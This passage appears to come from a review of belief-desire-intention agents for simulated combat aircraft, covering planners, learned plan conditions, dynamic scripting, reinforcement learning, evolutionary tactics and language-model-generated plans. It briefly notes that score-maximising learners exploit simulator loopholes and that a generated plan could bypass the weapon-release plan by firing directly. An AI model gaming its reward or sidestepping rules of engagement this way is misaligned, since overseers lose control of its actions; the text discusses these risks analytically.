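Suppose someone has described three actions for the patrol aircraft: flying to the vessel (25 minutes), trying once to read its name (5 minutes) and flying home (45 minutes). With the 30-minute reserve, these need 105 minutes of fuel, which is exactly what the aircraft had, so a planner would find that the aircraft can go after all. The written fly-past plan needed 110 minutes because its author had allowed ten for the pass. The planner still could not propose radioing a fishing boat unless someone had described that action too.

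Describing the actions is the hard part. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues explain that an action in a BDI program is usually just a call to software or hardware, with no statement of its effects, and that it may fail unpredictably. Detailed models of actions take a lot of work to build and often do not exist for surroundings that change quickly.

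Ciatto and colleagues also summarise an earlier survey, by Felipe Meneguzzi and Lavindra de Silva, of ways to join planners to BDI agents. Researchers have mostly used classical planners, which build a sequence from single actions, to create new plans. They have used hierarchical planners, which break a task into sub-tasks using ready-made methods, to look ahead through the plans an agent already has. They extended JACK, among other systems, in this second way.

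Looking ahead would help the patrol aircraft when all its sensors are broken. The ordinary BDI cycle sends it on a 20-minute flight to the imaging point before it tests any camera. A hierarchical planner would first simulate the nine combinations of route and sensor, find that none succeeds, and leave the agent to choose another plan. A pilot could still read every plan the agent might use, since the planner adds none. However, the forecast's accuracy depends on the action descriptions, and it would not include cloud that arrives at minute 29.

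*Generalised BDI Planning* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren, 2025) describes GePetto, an agent with no plan library. GePetto starts with a list of goals, the conditions under which each one matters, and descriptions of the available actions. Its planner looks for one *generalised plan*, a short program with loops and jumps, that can achieve several goals. When the agent is ready to act on a goal, it extracts an ordinary sequence of actions for that goal from the generalised plan.

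Meneguzzi and colleagues tested GePetto against an agent that planned for each goal separately. In a simulated warehouse with 15 locations and up to 50 packages, where no action failed, GePetto called its planner once, while the other agent called its planner once for every goal and spent much longer reasoning. In a simulated factory with ten machines and a 20 per cent chance of a breakdown at each turn, creating a generalised plan from scratch took orders of magnitude longer than planning goal by goal. The researchers therefore ran the planner beforehand to produce a partly finished plan, which the agent completed while running. GePetto was then once again the faster agent.

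In the harder test, the agent depended on something prepared in advance, much as an ordinary BDI agent does. Neither test included an agent with a handwritten library, so the results don't show how much slower an agent is when it plans for itself. GePetto's planner also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant and that actions have predictable outcomes, and neither assumption would hold against an enemy pilot.

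Crews cannot review plans before a mission if a planner generates them during it. They can review the goals and action descriptions, but the planner can use any combination of actions that these allow. Rao and Georgeff's simulated aircraft never flew wasteful trajectories because nobody had written such trajectories into a plan. With a planner, somebody has to specify that the aircraft should avoid waste and must stay out of another country's waters.

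*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) presents a tool that generates plans from a goal written in ATL, a logic for describing what agents can bring about whatever others do. The plans are in AgentSpeak, the language on which Jason is based, so programmers can read and check them as they would handwritten ones.

### Learning when a written plan works

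An agent can learn when to use the plans it has instead of creating new ones. Singh, Sardina, Padgham and Airiau worked on learning the context conditions of BDI plans. The invented stern conversion described earlier, in which the fighter turns in at 12 km, shows what such learning could add.

Suppose a simulated fighter flies that plan 20 times against aircraft moving at 250 metres a second and 20 times against aircraft moving at 200. It finishes behind the faster aircraft 18 times and behind the slower ones once. A learning program could split the results at 225 metres a second and estimate a 90 per cent chance of success above that speed and 5 per cent below it. The agent would then avoid the plan against slow aircraft, although the pilot never mentioned speed. But it would not turn at 10 km instead, as it should, because no plan in its library does that.

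An agent also learns only about plans that it tries. The patrol aircraft's imaging plan required 30 km of visibility, so the aircraft could not use its radar in haze and would never collect evidence that the condition was wrong. A designer could let it try plans whose conditions do not hold. This carries little risk in a simulator, but could destroy a real aircraft.

The record can mislead in other ways. If the infrared camera jams, the failure counts against the whole imaging plan, even though the radar might have worked. If the aircraft photographs a smoke-covered bridge and records a success, it wrongly learns that its plan works in smoke.

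The Dutch aerospace centre NLR applied learning of this kind to simulated fighters, using if-then rules instead of BDI plans. In *Improving Air-to-Air Combat Behavior Through Transparent Machine Learning*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2014) used *dynamic scripting*, a method from video games. Each fighter had 31 handwritten rules, and before each fight the program drew six of them to make a script. Every script also included a few default rules, such as flying towards the enemy's patrol area.

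Every rule started with a weight of 50, and a higher weight made a rule more likely to enter the next script. After a fight, the program calculated a score

$$f = 0.25 + 0.5w + 0.125s + 0.125m$$

where *w* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *s* is higher for a quick fight, and *m* is higher if the fighters used few missiles. The weight of each rule that had fired then changed by

$$\max\,[\,50(2f-1),\ -25\,]$$

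If *s* and *m* are both 0.5, a win gives a score of 0.875 and raises the weight by 37.5, while a loss gives 0.375 and lowers it by 12.5.

Two learning fighters fought one opponent that followed fixed scripts. To win, they had to shoot it down without losing either aircraft. In the hardest setting, the opponent picked a tactic at random, used it until it lost a fight, and then picked again. Toubman and colleagues ran 100 learning episodes of 250 fights each in this setting, with and without extra rules that let the pair exchange messages and respond to them.

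| Against an opponent with mixed tactics | Without coordination rules | With coordination rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate after the first 100 fights | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Fights until the pair had won half of the last 20 | 84 | 48 |
| Fights until the pair had won 80% of the last 20 | 130 | 104 |

The gain is ten percentage points, or 20 per cent relative to the lower rate, which is the figure given in the summary. Toubman and colleagues attribute it mainly to the coordinating pair having more evasive rules available, so it is unclear how much the messages themselves helped. A pair with the extra evasive rules but no messages would have been a fairer comparison. Against an opponent that fired only at close range, the pair without coordination rules learned faster.

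The method's main advantage is that people can read the scripts it produces. The rule the lead fighter favoured most was to turn towards an enemy when the wingman reported evading it, which a pilot can recognise as sensible and argue about. With 31 rules there are 736,281 possible sets of six, so the scripts can vary a good deal. But they contain only rules that people wrote, and a script can't use decoys unless someone has written a rule for them.

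In the doctoral thesis *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) distinguishes three ways for a pair of pilots to coordinate. Each pilot can watch the other without communicating, the lead can choose for both, or the two can exchange information and then each choose for itself. With the last method, both pilots have to learn what to say as well as what to do.

An instructor can freeze the learned scripts or let the opponents keep learning while trainees fight them. Continued learning should make the opponents harder to predict, but the instructor will not have approved everything they do. The 2014 experiment had no trainees, so it tested neither effect.

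### Searching for tactics that pilots have not used

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually comes to prefer actions that lead to more reward. Gorton and colleagues describe one well-known algorithm, Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q* of the reward to expect from each action *a* in each situation *s*. After every step it updates the estimate:

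$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the correction, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. Turning left has an estimate of 0.2 and earns no immediate reward, but it leads to a position whose best action is worth 0.8. The new estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.252. Over thousands of simulated fights, credit for ending up behind the enemy spreads back to the early turns that made it possible.

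DSTG built its small simulator ACE0 to try out methods like this. Papasimeon and Benke wanted to discover tactics and ways of operating that today's experts might not have considered, especially for autonomous aircraft. But they tested on the stern conversion, which every fighter pilot knows, because it is simple to explain and they could compare the results with handwritten agents. Success on this test shows that a method can find a good tactic people already know, which is easier to judge than whether a new tactic is good.

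The person who defines the reward now has much of the influence that a plan's author used to have. One score in ACE0 comes from earlier research on air combat:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\frac{A}{\pi}\right)+\left(1-\frac{T}{\pi}\right)\right]e^{-|R-R_d|/(\pi k)}$$

*A* is the fighter's angle from the target's tail, *T* is the target's angle from the fighter's nose, *R* is the distance between them, *R*<sub>d</sub> is the desired distance, and *k* sets how much distance matters. A fighter directly behind its target, pointing at it from the desired distance, scores 1. A fighter meeting the target head-on at the same distance scores 0.5, although an armed target could then shoot back.

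A stricter score gives 1 only if the fighter is within 60 degrees of the target's tail, has the target within 30 degrees of its nose, and is at a suitable range and speed. Otherwise it gives 0. This is closer to what a pilot wants, but an untrained agent may fly for a long time without getting any reward to learn from.

DSTG's university partners also tried *evolutionary algorithms*, which make random changes to a population of tactics and keep those that score best. Over five phases, they left progressively more to the program:

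| Phase | What people supplied | What the program changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A complete finite state machine for the stern conversion | Its numbers |
| 2 | The machine's separate behaviours | The rules for switching between them |
| 3 | Low-level flying commands | The behaviours themselves |
| 4 and 5 | A library of conditions and behaviours | The behaviour tree that combines them |

The first phase could correct the 12 km turning distance for a slower target, and a pilot could check the new distance. A manoeuvre built from low-level commands is much harder to follow. Papasimeon and Benke report that defining a workable score was one of the main challenges in all the evolutionary work.

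Another ACE0 project combined a planner with a control method that repeatedly predicts the near future, and had to forecast the movements of both its own aircraft and the opponent's. Papasimeon and Benke call the resulting pilot high-performing but give no figures. A further project generated new sequences of actions from examples of successful ones. Papasimeon and Benke's reinforcement learning work was still in progress in 2021, and they were considering which methods to move into DSTG's larger simulators.

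They also ask how to measure the novelty and robustness of a discovered tactic. Robustness is the more pressing problem, because a program that searches for the highest score will exploit whatever the simulator permits, such as an aircraft reversing its heading instantly. Papasimeon and Benke warn that ACE0 may miss details that matter in a larger simulation, and that a method that works in ACE0 may take too long elsewhere.

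Modern reinforcement learning usually stores the learned behaviour in a neural network, a large set of numerical weights. Gorton and colleagues note that the reasons for the agent's actions are therefore only implicit. Crews can watch a simulated pilot trained this way but cannot check its tactics by reading them, as they could with a dMARS plan. Gorton and colleagues also considered it a significant challenge to build learning agents that both manoeuvre tactically and operate weapons and sensors. Their recommendations include more work on combat beyond visual range, on cooperation, and on behaviour models with several levels. A BDI agent could supply the upper level, using readable plans to choose tactics, while learned behaviour carries them out.

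### Plans written by language models

A large language model can write a plan in a BDI language from a description of the agent's goal and available actions. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys 62 works, 51 of which concern generating plans. Most of the language-model plans in these works are text, which is hard to verify.

Ciatto and colleagues required stricter output from the language model. When their agent has no applicable plan for an intention, it suspends that intention and sends the model a prompt with the goal, the agent's beliefs, its existing plans, its possible actions and a plain-language description of each. The model must return a trigger, conditions and steps in a fixed format that an ordinary program can read into the plan library. It may add new goals and beliefs but no new actions.

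The test agent had to reach home on a simulated grid, where it could see only the neighbouring squares. The researchers' own solution has three plans. The agent does nothing if it is already home, moves there if home is next to it, and otherwise moves in a random free direction and tries again. The researchers ran each of four models five times.

| Source of the plans | Runs that reached home | Average number of plans | Average number written in general terms |
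|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Researchers' solution | All | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Ciatto and colleagues checked the plans by running the agent, by scoring them by hand for faults such as misused beliefs, and by asking another language model to compare them with the expert solution. Running the agent is the strongest check. Gemini's plans would probably have looked good to a reviewer, because they were all written in general terms and misused none of the agent's goals or beliefs, but its agent reached home only once.

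Five runs on one small task cannot rank the models reliably. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five runs about once in every 13 sets of five. Developers have also since released stronger models, so the success rates are poor evidence of what current models can do.

Larger tests exist outside the BDI field. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, generated 2,296 easy planning problems about workflows and checked the answers against a formal description of each problem. The best openly available model gave a valid plan 86 per cent of the time and an optimal plan 69 per cent of the time. If a mission needed ten such plans and errors were independent, all ten would be valid in about 22 per cent of missions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also checked plans against formal models, and found little evidence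 that clever prompts or the design of the agent around the model give it the ability to plan.

A programmer can read a generated BDI plan, correct it and keep it in the library. But if the agent uses the plan as soon as it arrives, nobody has time to inspect it first. The model may also take many seconds to answer, and an enemy closing at 600 metres a second comes 3 km nearer in five seconds. Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the affected intention so that the agent can carry on with others.

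Restricting the model to known actions isn't enough to make a plan safe, because firing a missile is a known action. A generated plan could bypass the single weapon-release plan described earlier by firing directly. The designer would have to build the rules of engagement into the firing action so that every plan has to follow them.

In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, 2026), the language model attaches postconditions to each plan, stating what should be true afterwards, that a program can verify. For the aircraft at the bridge, a postcondition requiring a clear view of the whole bridge would fail because of the smoke. But the model would have to include that postcondition, and software would have to recognise smoke in a photograph.

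Halldale's *AI Agents Now Manage Fighter Formations in Simulation* (2025) reports a demonstration by the company RTDynamics in which a separate language-model agent flew each simulated fighter and the agents coordinated as a formation. An operator could send them to intercept an enemy and later say only "resume CAP" (combat air patrol), and they returned to their original position, direction and altitude. A BDI agent can also do this, by suspending an intention and resuming it, but a language model lets the operator give the order in ordinary words. Halldale reports no measurements, so it is unclear how often the agents misunderstood orders.

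### The agents that trainees could not identify

The agents in DSTG's 2026 experiment, which participants could not tell from human role players, appear to have learned by example. They took part in training for air battle managers, who direct aircraft from radar screens. According to the Australian Department of Defence, researchers watched experienced operators in simulated control rooms, noting how they communicated, set priorities and decided under pressure. They then refined the agents to match the behaviour of high-performing teams. DSTG worked with Macquarie University and the simulation company PLEXSYS, and they built the agents into PLEXSYS's training software.

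Simon Hosking, one of the DSTG scientists, said the work first examined whether agents could learn to replicate expert operators, then how large language models could help the agents talk naturally with trainees. The department does not call them BDI agents or name the learning method, and it is unclear how much of the conversation in the experiment came from a language model. The department also does not report the number of participants, the length of the sessions or how participants made their judgements. The result is therefore weak evidence for any particular design, and no evidence for or against plan libraries.

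Copying operators avoids interviewing them about their decisions, which is slow and gives incomplete explanations. But the copies can learn only from situations that the researchers observed. Seeing how the copies respond when a trainee does something none of those operators had faced would be a harder test than asking people which voice belongs to a person.
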